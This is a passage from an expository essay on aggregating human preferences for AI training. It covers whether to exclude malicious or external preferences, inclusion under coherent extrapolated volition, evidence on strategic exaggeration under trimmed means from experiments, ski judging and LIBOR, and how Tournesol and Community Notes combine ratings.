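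Counting external preferences does sometimes count the same thing more than once. If nine people want Ana to be better off purely out of concern for her, adding their preferences to hers counts her welfare ten times. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng makes this point in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, although he would still count the happiness people feel when they see others helped. Anyone who counts such feelings needs a separate reason to ignore Victor's pleasure in other people's suffering.

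Dworkin's other argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences weigh the same, so Dworkin argued that a utilitarian can't be neutral about a theory that denies this. Chang finds the argument too broad, because it would also discard the political preferences of anyone with a rival theory, including egalitarians. He adds that one can consistently think a view false and still count its supporters' wishes. But the policies of a utilitarian who does this depend partly on how popular bad ideas are. Chang prefers a simpler reason for excluding the Nazi's preference, which is that we add up preferences because we owe everyone equal concern, and that gives us no reason to satisfy a preference for treating some people as worth less. The same reasoning excludes benevolence that favours one's own group. Harsanyi at first counted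 such partial sympathies, but according to Chang he later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

Ruth's preference is personal if she doesn't want to see the name in her own conversations, and external if she wants nobody to see it. Dworkin would have excluded even some personal preferences that come from moral convictions, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that, by this logic, a planner should try to make environmentalists recycle less, because their satisfaction in recycling wouldn't count. He would count moral and religious convictions about how to live one's own life, but not the wish to impose them on others. On this view, a setting for each user would give Ruth everything she is entitled to.

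Applied strictly, this rule would remove much of the ordinary training data. Labelers usually judge answers that other people will read, and someone who marks instructions for a robbery as unacceptable is expressing a preference about what others get. A developer could keep these judgments as evidence about who might be harmed, without counting them as preferences to satisfy. That would require asking labelers what harm they expect as well as which answer they prefer.

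### Laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin called the removal of objectionable preferences "laundering". He distinguished input filters, which exclude certain preferences from the count, from output filters, such as legal rights, which block certain results whatever people want. Dropping Victor's wish for bad medical advice is an input filter, and a fixed rule that the chatbot must never deliberately harm a patient is an output filter. Dworkin relied on rights because votes don't separate personal preferences from external ones. Labelers' comparisons don't separate them either. Goodin thought rights were not enough, since a government that counts a humiliating preference has already shown disrespect, even if a right later blocks the result.

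Goodin wanted to launder preferences without imposing outside values, so he looked for reasons within people's own preferences. A smoker who keeps trying to quit would rather not want cigarettes, and we can respect that wish by ignoring the craving. People might also agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. His boldest argument is that a sadist's own preference implies that public policy should uphold the victim's dignity, because the sadist gets more satisfaction from humiliating a person than from kicking a dog only because society recognises the person's dignity.

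Victor may not fit this description. If he wants the minority to suffer and doesn't care how society regards them, the developer would be attributing to him a preference he doesn't have. Goodin conceded that his internal reasons might not exclude every preference we want to exclude, and that we might then have to appeal to independent ideals. Goodin's remaining argument, which is close to Harsanyi's, is that sympathy for people is the reason to add up their preferences, and sympathy gives no support to a preference for hurting them. This argument applies to Victor whatever his psychology, but it is a moral judgment about him, which Goodin had hoped to avoid.

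### Rawls and the limits of the reasonable

John Rawls asked which objections a political system has to answer. In *Political Liberalism*, he calls people reasonable if they will propose fair terms of cooperation, keep to them when others do, and accept that careful thinkers can disagree about religion and morality. One of his fundamental claims, according to *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, is that it is unreasonable to expect someone to endorse a view they can't reconcile with their own reasonable view. If Ruth accepts that others may live differently, she is reasonable, and the developer owes her a justification that doesn't assume her religion is false. Victor offers the minority no fair terms, so the developer doesn't have to design a chatbot he could accept.

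This limit applies to justification and doesn't take away anyone's basic rights. The citizens Rawls calls unreasonable can still vote, so a developer can't cite Rawls to justify deleting Victor's account.

The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that Nazis and religious extremists are among the people we most need a government to control. A theory that justifies power only to reasonable people seems to leave out the people on whom the government will use it. A defender of Rawls can answer that no terms would satisfy both Victor and the people he wants to hurt, and that someone who refuses fair terms has little ground to complain when others enforce them. Those in power might also call any unfamiliar religion unreasonable. Rawls's definition offers some protection, because Ruth counts as reasonable if she will live on fair terms with people who disagree with her, even if her beliefs are illiberal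 or implausible.

### Distance from everyone else

Finally, a developer might exclude people only because their reports are far from the rest. Suppose the first entry of a preference vector is the weight on harming the minority and the second is the weight on never writing God's name in full. The 98 report (0, 0), Victor reports (10, 0) and Ruth reports (0, 10), so Victor and Ruth are each 10 units from the 98. A rule that drops anyone more than 5 units away from the 98 drops both, and a rule with a limit of 15 keeps both. If Ruth cared twice as much and reported (0, 20), the rule with a limit of 15 would drop her and keep Victor.

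| Criterion | Victor's wish to harm the minority | Ruth's religious objection |
|---|---|---|
| One real person, one voice | Counts | Counts |
| Informed and consistent | Counts | Counts |
| Sincere | Counts | Counts |
| Not antisocial (Harsanyi) | Does not count | Counts |
| Not external (Dworkin, as Chang revises him) | Does not count | Counts for her own conversations |
| Reasonable (Rawls) | Needs no answer | Needs an answer |
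| Within 5 units of the majority | Does not count | Does not count |

Only the criteria based on content distinguish the two. Excluding reports by distance also fails to remove malicious ones when malice is common. If 60 of the 100 people shared Victor's wish, his report would be in the middle of the pool, and the most distant reports might come from the people he wants to hurt.

Excluding people by distance leaves less room for censorship because nobody has to judge what other people want, although whoever chooses the scale still affects who counts as remote. Alternatively, a developer can use distance only to decide which reports to check.

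### The case for excluding nobody

One argument for including everyone is that people have equal standing. If a system will affect Victor's life, he has a claim to be heard about it, however bad some of his other wishes are. Another is that whoever sets the criterion for exclusion can determine the result. If 55 people want one policy and 45 want another, a developer can reverse the decision by excluding 11 members of the majority as incompetent. Exclusion may also lead to conflict. Conitzer and colleagues note that people who feel badly served might pool their resources and build their own AI, and that systems with different goals could conflict.

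In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving an extremely advanced AI a goal that includes everyone. As Arbital explains the current version, the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. Extrapolation might change what Victor wants, but the proposal doesn't require him to improve before he counts.

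Arbital gives moral and political reasons for including all living people. Alice can't expect Carol and Dennis to accept an AI that follows her wishes instead of Bob's, so counting everyone is an obvious point of agreement. Young children and isolated tribes can't support or oppose the project, but ignoring them seems unkind. They will also live in the future it shapes, and their relatives might object if they were left out.

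The entry leaves out other mammals because caring about them might be a mistake, their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and humans who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. It acknowledges that the first two reasons could also justify leaving out every human who didn't help to build the AI. It avoids that conclusion by pointing out that animals can't support the project or resent being excluded from it. It gives a similar reason for omitting the dead, whom the living could choose to include later. This political argument doesn't justify including infants, who can't protest either, so their inclusion depends on the moral argument and on their families.

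A commenter on the entry disputes that equal weight for every living person is the obvious choice. Other people might propose weights based on present influence, or want to count past or future generations. If the aim is to prevent conflict, powerful people may need more than an equal share so that they don't oppose the project. *SIAI CV critique* argues that the 2004 proposal tries to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's design but neglects the politics of who builds it.

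*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for starting with only part of humanity. Other critics argue that the designers lose nothing by leaving people out if including them wouldn't change the result, and gain if including them would make it worse by the designers' standards. But every group can make this argument for itself, so it gives outsiders no reason to accept the designers' choice. It also assumes that the designers' standards are better than those they might learn from others.

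Arbital considers how including everyone could go badly wrong if 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, wanted to own artificial people as slaves. Its proposed safeguard lets the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors approve or reject the result, but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone but discards the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if those people had unchecked power. The contributors then vote again, and a second rejection shuts the AI down. Like Harsanyi's proposal, the second attempt removes part of a person and keeps the rest. People who would have acted alone if they had the power can hardly complain about this, but the safeguard gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

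### One hostile member and the price of agreement

Giving everyone a veto gives hostile members bargaining power, even though it might seem to be the safest form of inclusion. A member who wants to harm a minority could refuse every agreement until the others let him do it. How much he can extract depends on what happens if they don't agree. If the present situation would simply continue, nobody has to accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than they are now.

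The fallback in one version of coherent extrapolated volition is much more dangerous. Delegates for every person negotiate over what the AI should do, and they must act as though random dictatorship would settle the matter, although no lottery takes place. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows that a few fanatics could exploit this. A note added to the Arbital entry in 2023 gives figures that we can work through. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, which is 100 times as bad for them as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth

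$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

to each of the other 99%. They would therefore rather let the fanatics use all the world's resources than take their chances. In the note, Yudkowsky accepts this as a sufficient reason not to use the lottery as the starting point.

Majority voting would remove the threat, but Cederborg points out that even a narrow majority could do anything it liked to everyone else. He proposes instead that the AI ignore any preference about a person, say Steve, unless it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. The same protection applies to everyone, and nobody has to leave the pool. The rule excludes Victor's wish to harm the minority but counts Ruth's objection about her own conversations. Unlike Dworkin's test, it keeps benevolent preferences.

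The rule still depends on what counts as concern. A fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul, and describe the wish to punish him as concern for his well-being. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading to rule this out, but the developer would have to choose that reading before setting aside the fanatic's preference.

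## Experiments and field data on how people respond to trimming

The fanatic who describes punishment as concern is changing what he says so that the rule won't exclude him. People can adjust to trimming too, and if they do, the trimmed mean is no longer applied to the kind of reports it was designed for. Economists have studied this with a theorem, laboratory experiments, and data from ski judges and banks.

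### The equilibrium under a trimmed mean

Louis and colleagues worked out what happens when everyone knows about the trimming and wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. In their model, an odd number *n* of people each report a number from 0 to 1. The rule drops the ω highest and ω lowest reports and averages the rest.

The usual definition of equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report, predicts almost nothing here. If five people all report 0.3 and the rule drops one report at each end, a single person who reports something else has no effect. Everyone reporting 0.3 is therefore an equilibrium even if all five want 0.9. Louis and colleagues instead look for a strong equilibrium, where no group of people could all gain by changing their reports together. They prove that one always exists and that its outcome is unique. It is the median of the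 *n* ideals and *n* − 1 phantoms, as in Moulin's theorem, with phantom *j* at

$$\kappa_j = \min\left\{\max\left\{0,\ \frac{j-\omega}{n-2\omega}\right\},\ 1\right\}$$

This is the trimmed mean when *j* people report 1 and everyone else reports 0. Unless the rule keeps only the median, everyone who wants less than the outcome reports 0 and everyone who wants more reports 1. Only someone whose ideal is exactly the outcome may report a number in between.

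Suppose five people have the ideals 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Rule | Phantoms | Result if all are honest | Reports in equilibrium | Result in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.62 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| Olympic mean (one dropped at each end) | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.7 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.667 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.7 | Honest reports are one possibility | 0.7 |

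People submit the same two zeros and three ones under the mean and the Olympic mean. The Olympic mean drops one report of each kind, which raises the average from 0.6 to about 0.667. Trimming doesn't discourage anyone from exaggerating, because two of the three ones still count. If the person who wants 0.7 reported honestly, the Olympic mean would fall to 0.567, further from their ideal.

Louis and colleagues also prove that, in equilibrium, more trimming never moves the result away from the median person's ideal or towards the middle of the scale. This pattern does not hold for honest reports. If five people's ideals are 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, honest reports give 0.332 under the mean, 0.22 under the Olympic mean and 0.3 under the median, while strategic reports give 0.36, 0.33 and 0.3. A designer who trims in the hope of a moderate result may therefore get a less moderate one.

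*Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of this work, adds that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the minimum payoff. The example with five people shows both effects. The total distance between the result and the five ideals falls from 1.1 under the mean to 1.03 under the Olympic mean and 1.0 under the median, while the distance for the person who wants 0.1 rises from 0.5 to 0.57 and 0.6. Trimming affected minorities the same way in the two-group model, but here the effect occurs because people exaggerate.

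### How much people need to know

The theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone else's ideal, which is rarely true outside a small committee. Li and colleagues relax this assumption for the ordinary mean and leave trimmed means to future work. Suppose each person knows only that the others' ideals are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With five people, anyone whose ideal is below 0.4 then reports 0, and anyone whose ideal is above 0.6 reports 1. A person with an ideal *t* between 0.4 and 0.6 reports 5*t* − 2, so someone who wants 0.45 reports 0.25. This means 80% of possible ideals lead to a report of 0 or 1. With 100 people the share is 99%, because people exaggerate more when each has less influence.

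People can also find the equilibrium by trial and error. If they take turns changing their reports, each responding only to the current reports, they approach an equilibrium without learning what the others want.

Exaggeration is simplest for people whose utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the impact model. They have no ideal point that the result could overshoot, so each person's best report is the permitted vector that scores highest by their own weights, whatever others report.

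All these predictions depend on people pursuing even a tiny gain. On a scale from 0 to 1, one person among 100 can change the mean by at most 0.01, and one among 10,000 by at most 0.0001. In a large pool, a mild dislike of lying or indifference might therefore stop people from exaggerating. The laboratory experiments used groups of five, where a person can gain much more by exaggerating.

### A laboratory test of the three rules

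Louis and colleagues tested their predictions on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a destination, a whole number from 1 to 100. The experimenters gave each student a different starting point and paid them more the closer the destination was to it. Forty-five students played under each of the three rules, for about 80 rounds, in groups that changed every round. Students could see everyone's starting point and had at least 20 seconds to revise their votes while a screen showed everyone's current vote, the resulting destination and the payoffs.

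The researchers chose starting points where the three rules should give different results. The rules produce nearly the same outcome when the median person is near the middle of the scale, as in many randomly chosen groups. The average distances below, in points on the scale, are therefore larger than they would be in a typical group.

| Average distance | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
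| Result from the median person's starting point | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| Result from the centre of the scale | 15.63 | 20.28 | 31.05 |
| Result from the strong equilibrium | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| Result from the result of honest votes | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| Vote from own starting point, everyone | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |
| Vote from own starting point, median person | 16.98 | 14.27 | 2.78 |
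| Vote from own starting point, second and fourth | 22.49 | 23.57 | 10.40 |
| Vote from own starting point, lowest and highest | 18.68 | 16.79 | 18.60 |

As the theorem predicts, more trimming moved the results closer to the median person's starting point and further from the centre of the scale. Under the mean and the Olympic mean, most votes were at 1 or 100. A mixture of the equilibrium (77% weight) and the honest result (23%) best described the results under these two rules.

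Dropping the highest and lowest votes (the Olympic mean) hardly made people more honest. The average vote was 20.28 points from the voter's starting point under the mean and 19.53 under the Olympic mean, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The improvement was statistically significant but small among the median voters and among those with the lowest and highest starting points. Only the median rule made a large difference, mainly among people in the middle, whose votes were on average less than three points from their starting points.

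The people with the lowest and highest starting points misreported by 18.60 points even under the median, about as much as under the mean. Misreporting neither helped nor hurt them. The median still gave the right result, but their reports are a poor record of what they want. A developer who plans to reuse the data, for example to measure how far opinions differ, can't assume the reports are honest just because the rule is strategyproof.

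The experiment also made strategic voting unusually easy, since the students could try out a false vote and see its effect on their payoff before the round ended. This makes the experiment a fair test of the theorem, but people probably exaggerate less when they vote once and never see the other votes.

### Dividing a budget

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports an experiment with a harder task. In Karlsruhe, 120 participants in fixed groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects. The experimenters gave each person an ideal division and paid them less the further the group's decision was from it. Half the groups used the mean, and the other half used a normalized median, which takes the median amount for each project and rescales the three amounts to add up to 100. (If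 all the medians are zero, as in the example of the three people with three goals, it splits the budget equally.) For each set of ideals, the groups first played five rounds in which people knew only their own ideal, then three in which they knew everyone's.

Rescaling means the normalized median is no longer strategyproof. One set of ideals was (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). If everyone reports honestly, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, so the rule rescales them to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The first person can get their ideal of (20, 20, 60) by reporting (35, 35, 30). The medians then become 10, 10 and 30, and rescaling doubles them. Puppe and Rollmann write that none of their participants managed to exploit such an opportunity.

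Under the mean, people usually voted for an extreme when it was easy to see which extreme would help them. Fewer found the best vote when it was harder to work out. The five votes rarely produced exactly the predicted equilibrium outcome, since one person's deviation is enough to miss it. That outcome occurred in 8 of the 288 decisions under the mean and 39 of the 288 under the normalized median.

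People voted honestly more often under the normalized median than under the mean, but less often than Puppe and Rollmann had expected. As in Cyprus, people whose vote couldn't change the result often misreported anyway. The group's decision matched what honest votes would have produced in 39 of 288 cases under the normalized median and never under the mean. Average welfare was significantly higher under the normalized median. About 77% of its decisions were Pareto-optimal, compared with 70% under the mean, but this difference was significant only in the rounds where people knew each other's ideals.

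Puppe and Rollmann chose the ideals so that both rules would give the same outcome if everyone played each rule's most obvious equilibrium. The normalized median did better because mistakes and half-hearted strategies did less damage under it. This supports using a median even when nobody expects people to be honest, but the experiment compared the median only with the mean, not with lighter forms of trimming.

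### Ski judges before and after the change

Unlike the students in these experiments, professional judges have reason to care what others think of their votes. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied judges in freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform jumps and tricks in a large channel of snow. Each judge scores every run from 0 to 100. Before the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores. From that season on, there were six judges, or occasionally seven, and the highest and lowest scores were dropped before averaging. They collected 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between 2012/13 and 2023/24.

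Nobody can observe a judge's honest opinion, so the study tested for favouritism towards athletes from the judge's own country. The judges on a panel all come from different countries, so the other judges' scores for the same run serve as a comparison. The first two rows of the table give the average difference between the compatriot judge's score and the other judges' scores. The last two rows show how often the compatriot judge gave the highest score on the panel.

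| | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Men: extra points for compatriots | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Women: extra points for compatriots | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Men: compatriot judge gave the highest score | 28.1% (20% expected by chance) | 19.4% (16.7% expected) |
| Women: compatriot judge gave the highest score | 27.9% (20% expected by chance) | 21.2% (16.7% expected) |

These are raw comparisons. Krumer and colleagues also ran a regression that compares scores within the same run and adjusts for how generous each judge was in each season. Without trimming, the estimated favouritism was 0.365 points, with a standard error of 0.119, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With trimming, it was 0.125 points, which is not significantly different from zero. They attribute this 66% reduction mainly to the trimming.

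However, the reduction of 0.240 points is not statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.168, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of more than half a point to a small increase. The bias was significant before the change and insignificant after it, but that doesn't establish that it fell. Among the eleven samples and subsamples in the study, the change in bias is significant at the 5% level only in the men's finals, where favouritism fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points. In the women's finals it fell only from 0.477 to 0.468, and the women's compatriot judges still gave the highest score significantly more often than chance would predict.

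Several other things changed along with the rule. The sixth judge reduces the measured favouritism if that judge agrees with the compatriot. Krumer and colleagues calculate that this could explain a reduction of at most 20% when the compatriot judge gives the highest score, far less than the estimated 66%. But the margin of error is wide enough that the true reduction could be 20%.

Around the 2019/20 season, the sport also introduced an automatic alert that warns the head judge when scores are far apart. The alert could have discouraged favouritism even without trimming. But the spread of scores within a run did not shrink after the alert was introduced, which suggests that it had little effect on judges in general.

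A third difference is that the result sheets now mark the dropped scores, so anyone can see whose score didn't count. The judges' names and scores were public before, but nobody had labelled a score as too extreme to use. If this label caused the change in the judges' behaviour, we shouldn't expect the same effect on a platform that trims scores silently.

The judges also changed between the two periods. Of the study's 55 judges, 29 scored in the years without trimming and 38 in the years with it, so only 12 appear in both. The regression adjusts for some judges being stricter than others, but not for some favouring their compatriots more. Part of the reduction may therefore come from new judges who would have favoured their compatriots less under either rule. Snowboard halfpipe has always dropped the extreme scores, so researchers could use it to look for changes in judging unrelated to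 trimming.

### Why a dropped score can still pay

The study includes a run that six judges scored 90, 90, 92, 93, 93 and 94. The rule drops one 90 and the 94, so the average is 92. If the judge who gave 94 really thought the run deserved 91, an honest score would have made the result 91.5. The exaggeration would then have raised the result by half a point, as much as under a plain average. Raising the 94 to 99 would not have changed the trimmed average but would have added 0.83 points to the plain average.

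Trimming therefore removes the reward for large exaggerations but may leave the reward for small ones unchanged. The favouritism in freeski was small, well under one point on average, so a judge who cared only about the athlete's result would often have had little reason to stop. If trimming did change the judges' behaviour, they probably had some other motive, such as not wanting the result sheet to mark their score as dropped.

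Banks tried to manipulate benchmark interest rates even though the rates were trimmed averages. LIBOR was the average of the rates at which banks said they could borrow from each other, after the highest and lowest quarters of the reports were dropped. Euribor, its European counterpart, dropped 15% at each end. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on such rates, which gave banks an incentive to misreport. In 2012, the American futures regulator fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting, and UBS agreed to a penalty of $1.5 billion.

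Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, calculated how far banks could have moved these rates. They took the banks' actual reports from January 2005 to June 2012, changed those of one, two or three banks, and recalculated the rates. On 29 June 2012, for example, seven banks reported rates for the Australian dollar. If the bank with the lowest report had matched the highest, 4.03% would have replaced 3.99% in the average of the middle five, and the published rate would have risen by 0.8 basis points (0.008 percentage points).

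| Three-month rate | Banks on the panel | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 basis points | 1.50 basis points |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 basis points | 0.54 basis points |

Even effects this small can involve large sums. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could make or lose €68 million from a one-basis-point change in LIBOR or Euribor, so a change of 0.45 basis points would be worth about €31 million. A larger panel reduces the effect of one bank. The median would have reduced that effect by about a third compared with the trimmed mean, while the untrimmed mean was the easiest rule to manipulate. Picking one bank's report at random did no better on average than trimming and made the results more volatile.

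The calculation shows what banks could have done if the other reports had stayed the same. It can't show how much trimming affected the banks' behaviour because, as Krumer and colleagues point out, the researchers never observed the same banks under an untrimmed rule. Eisl and colleagues considered it close to impossible to detect manipulation on a particular day from the numbers, because banks moved in and out of the middle of the panel so often. Investigators relied on emails and telephone calls instead.

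Economists at the University of Amsterdam and the German Institute for Economic Research concluded that large groups of panel banks could also have formed a cartel. They found that the rates remained vulnerable even after the reforms, according to the University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017). These findings fit the strong equilibrium in Louis and colleagues' theorem, which allows groups to coordinate and still predicts extreme reports under trimming.

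### Self-interest, reputation and a shared standard

In the laboratory, trimming had little effect on exaggeration until only the median was left. In ski judging, dropping the highest and lowest scores may have removed most of the favouritism. These findings are compatible because the laboratory participants and the ski judges wanted different things.

The students' payments depended only on how far the result was from a number the experimenters had given them. If a student given 70 voted 100, the vote was strategic, and nobody could call it wrong. The judges, however, were supposed to apply the same five criteria, such as difficulty and execution, so their honest scores should have been close together. When someone's score is far from the others under a shared standard, observers may suspect a mistake or bias. That suspicion could affect the judges' careers, because their names were public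 and a ski federation decided each season whom to appoint. Krumer and colleagues describe a conflict between a judge's private preference for one athlete and the desire for a good reputation, and they note that theory alone can't determine which is stronger.

Franaszek and Lewandowski, in *Consensus Seeking*, analyse a version of the Borda count that excludes the juror whose scores deviate most from the mean. They find that exclusion encourages jurors to align their scores with the mean. It is likely to reduce manipulation if the jurors' preferences are similar and their subjective part is small compared to the objective part. The students' preferences had no objective part.

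Trimming gives judges the same reason to hide a flaw that only they noticed as to hide favouritism towards a compatriot, so a score close to the mean isn't necessarily honest. If trimming had made the freeski judges conform in general, their scores for the same run should have become more alike. The typical spread stayed at about two points, and in men's runs without a compatriot on the panel it rose slightly, from 2.24 to 2.32. The judges therefore showed no sign of suppressing their disagreements, at least when they share a detailed standard and have years of training.

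Labelers who rate AI outputs for pay resemble the judges more than the students when they apply written instructions. They usually have no personal stake in how the model answers, and each has very little influence on it. They can't see the other ratings, so they couldn't work out the best exaggeration. Their reputation depends on the company that hires them, which may measure quality by their agreement with other labelers. For these labelers, conformity is a greater danger than exaggeration. Someone who recognises an antisemitic trope that most others miss might mark the answer as harmless to avoid looking careless, and no aggregation rule could recover the judgment they withheld.

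Laboratory experiments are a better guide when developers ask the public about contested values, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, because there is no shared standard and many people care about the result. Campaigners can also tell their supporters what to report, which substitutes for the information that students in the experiments got from their screens. Dropping a few reports at each end would then do little to discourage exaggeration and would shift the result towards the larger camp. A median would remove most of the reward for exaggerating a single score, but it would ignore how strongly people feel.

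Many projects will fall between these cases, and developers could test how their own labelers respond by telling a randomly chosen half that the highest and lowest scores will not count. They could keep panel size, quality checks and all other instructions the same for everyone. A few items with known answers would show whether the labelers who expect trimming become more accurate or only give more similar scores.

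## Deployed systems that aggregate public ratings

Platforms that let anyone vote can't test their raters the way a company can test its labelers. They receive ratings from enthusiasts, campaigners and fake accounts, and they still have to publish a result. Tournesol, a public platform for rating videos, limits how far each person can move a score. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, discounts support that comes from only one side. Public leaderboards of language models mostly fit the Bradley-Terry model to whatever votes they receive.

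### Who gets a vote on Tournesol

Tournesol's users pick any two YouTube videos and report which one they would recommend more widely, and how strongly, on a scale from −10 to 10. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that turns these comparisons into public scores. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. On average, each user had made about 19 comparisons and each video had appeared in about 11, which means that many scores must depend on very few people.

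The software first estimates how far it can trust each account to belong to a separate person. It gives a trust of 1 to anyone whose email address comes from a domain where people can't easily create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's but not Proton Mail's. Users can also vouch for each other and pass on part of their own trust. Someone with a trust of 1 who vouches for five people gives each of them 0.08, or 0.4 in total, and would pass on less than 0.8 even by vouching for a thousand. The people they vouch for may vouch for others, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches cannot change everyone's trust by more than four times that user's own trust.

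Untrusted accounts still get a small vote. For each video, the software adds up the trust of everyone who compared it, then lets the less trusted accounts share extra voting rights worth 2 plus a tenth of that sum. If 30 fully trusted people have compared a video, the untrusted accounts share 5 votes, whether there are 100 of them or 10,000. Obscure videos have less protection. If only one trusted person has compared a video, the untrusted accounts share 2.1 votes and outweigh that person. People who rate a video privately get half the usual voting rights, because outsiders can't check private ratings for signs of an attack.

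### How Tournesol rescales and combines scores

The software next fits a set of scores to each person's comparisons and puts everyone on a common scale. It does the rescaling with an adapted version of Mehestan, which Allouah and colleagues designed to rescale voters by comparing them with each other. Mehestan's guarantees require active voters, and most Tournesol users aren't active enough. Among users with a trust score of at least 0.1, the software therefore selects the 100 who have compared the most videos and matches everyone else's scale to theirs. This also reduces computing time on a small server. The drawback is that these 100 unusually active users determine what counts as a strong opinion.

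Tournesol's users mostly rate good videos, and unrated videos get a score of zero. Without a correction, an average rated video would look no better than an unrated one. The software therefore shifts the scale so that 15% of rated videos score below zero, which amounts to assuming that 15% of them are worse than a random YouTube video.

Tournesol then combines the scores for each video with a variant of the quadratically regularized median, with *L* set to 0.1. The variant aims for the 20% quantile, the level that a fifth of the votes fall below, instead of the median. A vote below the combined score therefore pulls on it four times as hard as a vote above it. (The printed formula swaps the two strengths, which would give the 80% quantile and contradict the stated purpose.) On the public scale, which runs from −100 to 100, one fully trusted person can lower a new video's score by about 10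 points but raise it by only 2.5. The untrusted accounts that share 2.1 votes on an obscure video could together lower its score by at most about 21 points and raise it by about 5.

This rule gives a minority more power to lower a video's score than a median would. Suppose 70 fully trusted people give a video a score of 1 on the internal scale and 30 give it −1. The median is 1 and the mean is 0.4, but Tournesol's rule gives −1. A minority of more than a fifth can therefore keep a video's score below zero, although it can't get a video recommended. Tournesol chose this rule to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good over videos that half the community loves and the other half hates.

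There is less evidence about how well the system works. In simulations where untrustworthy users wanted the exact opposite of what most others wanted, a small *L* gave more protection, but a larger *L* gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy. In the real data, many rescaled scores lay more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so the designers chose a unit that fits 90% of the scores and accepted that the rest would fall outside the scale. They report that several active users noticed an improvement, but they didn't survey users. Nobody has measured whether people who follow the recommendations end up with better videos.

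### How Community Notes separates leaning from helpfulness

On X, contributors can attach a short note to a misleading post, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have built similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the model at the core of X's system, which predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

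$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The term μ is the average rating, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is large when the rater and the note lean the same way, usually politically. The term *i*ₙ is the note's own helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X normally displays a note only if *i*ₙ is above 0.40.

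The system estimates raters' leanings and usual generosity, and notes' leanings and helpfulness, together from the ratings alone. It finds the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. Once the raters' values are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, with the raters' leanings on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's leaning, and the line's height at the neutral point, minus the raters' usual generosity, is the note's helpfulness.

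Suppose 90 of a note's 100 raters lean to one side, at −0.5, and 10 lean to the other, at 0.5. All 90 rate note A as helpful and all 10 rate it as not helpful. Note B gets "helpful" from 60% of each side. If we ignore the penalty and the raters' generosity, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Note A (one side only) | Note B (60% of each side) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trimmed mean (10% dropped at each end) | 1.00 | 0.625 |
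| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Height of the fitted line at the neutral point | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The trimmed mean gives note A a perfect score because it drops every person who objected. Community Notes puts note B ahead because a difference in leaning explains all the disagreement about note A. Trimming discounts ratings that are far from the others, while Community Notes discounts agreement that the raters' past behaviour already predicts. With only three possible ratings, nobody can submit an extreme number anyway. Community Notes also keeps raters with extreme leanings, and their support counts for a great deal when they back a note their side would normally reject.

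This gives a minority protection that it lacks under a median, but only if the model has learned the leaning that sets the minority apart. X uses a single dimension of leaning, so a religious minority spread evenly along the political axis gets no special protection. Selvam and colleagues explain that extra dimensions might lead the algorithm to build bridges between people who differ in their taste for humour or writing style.

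### How raters lose their influence

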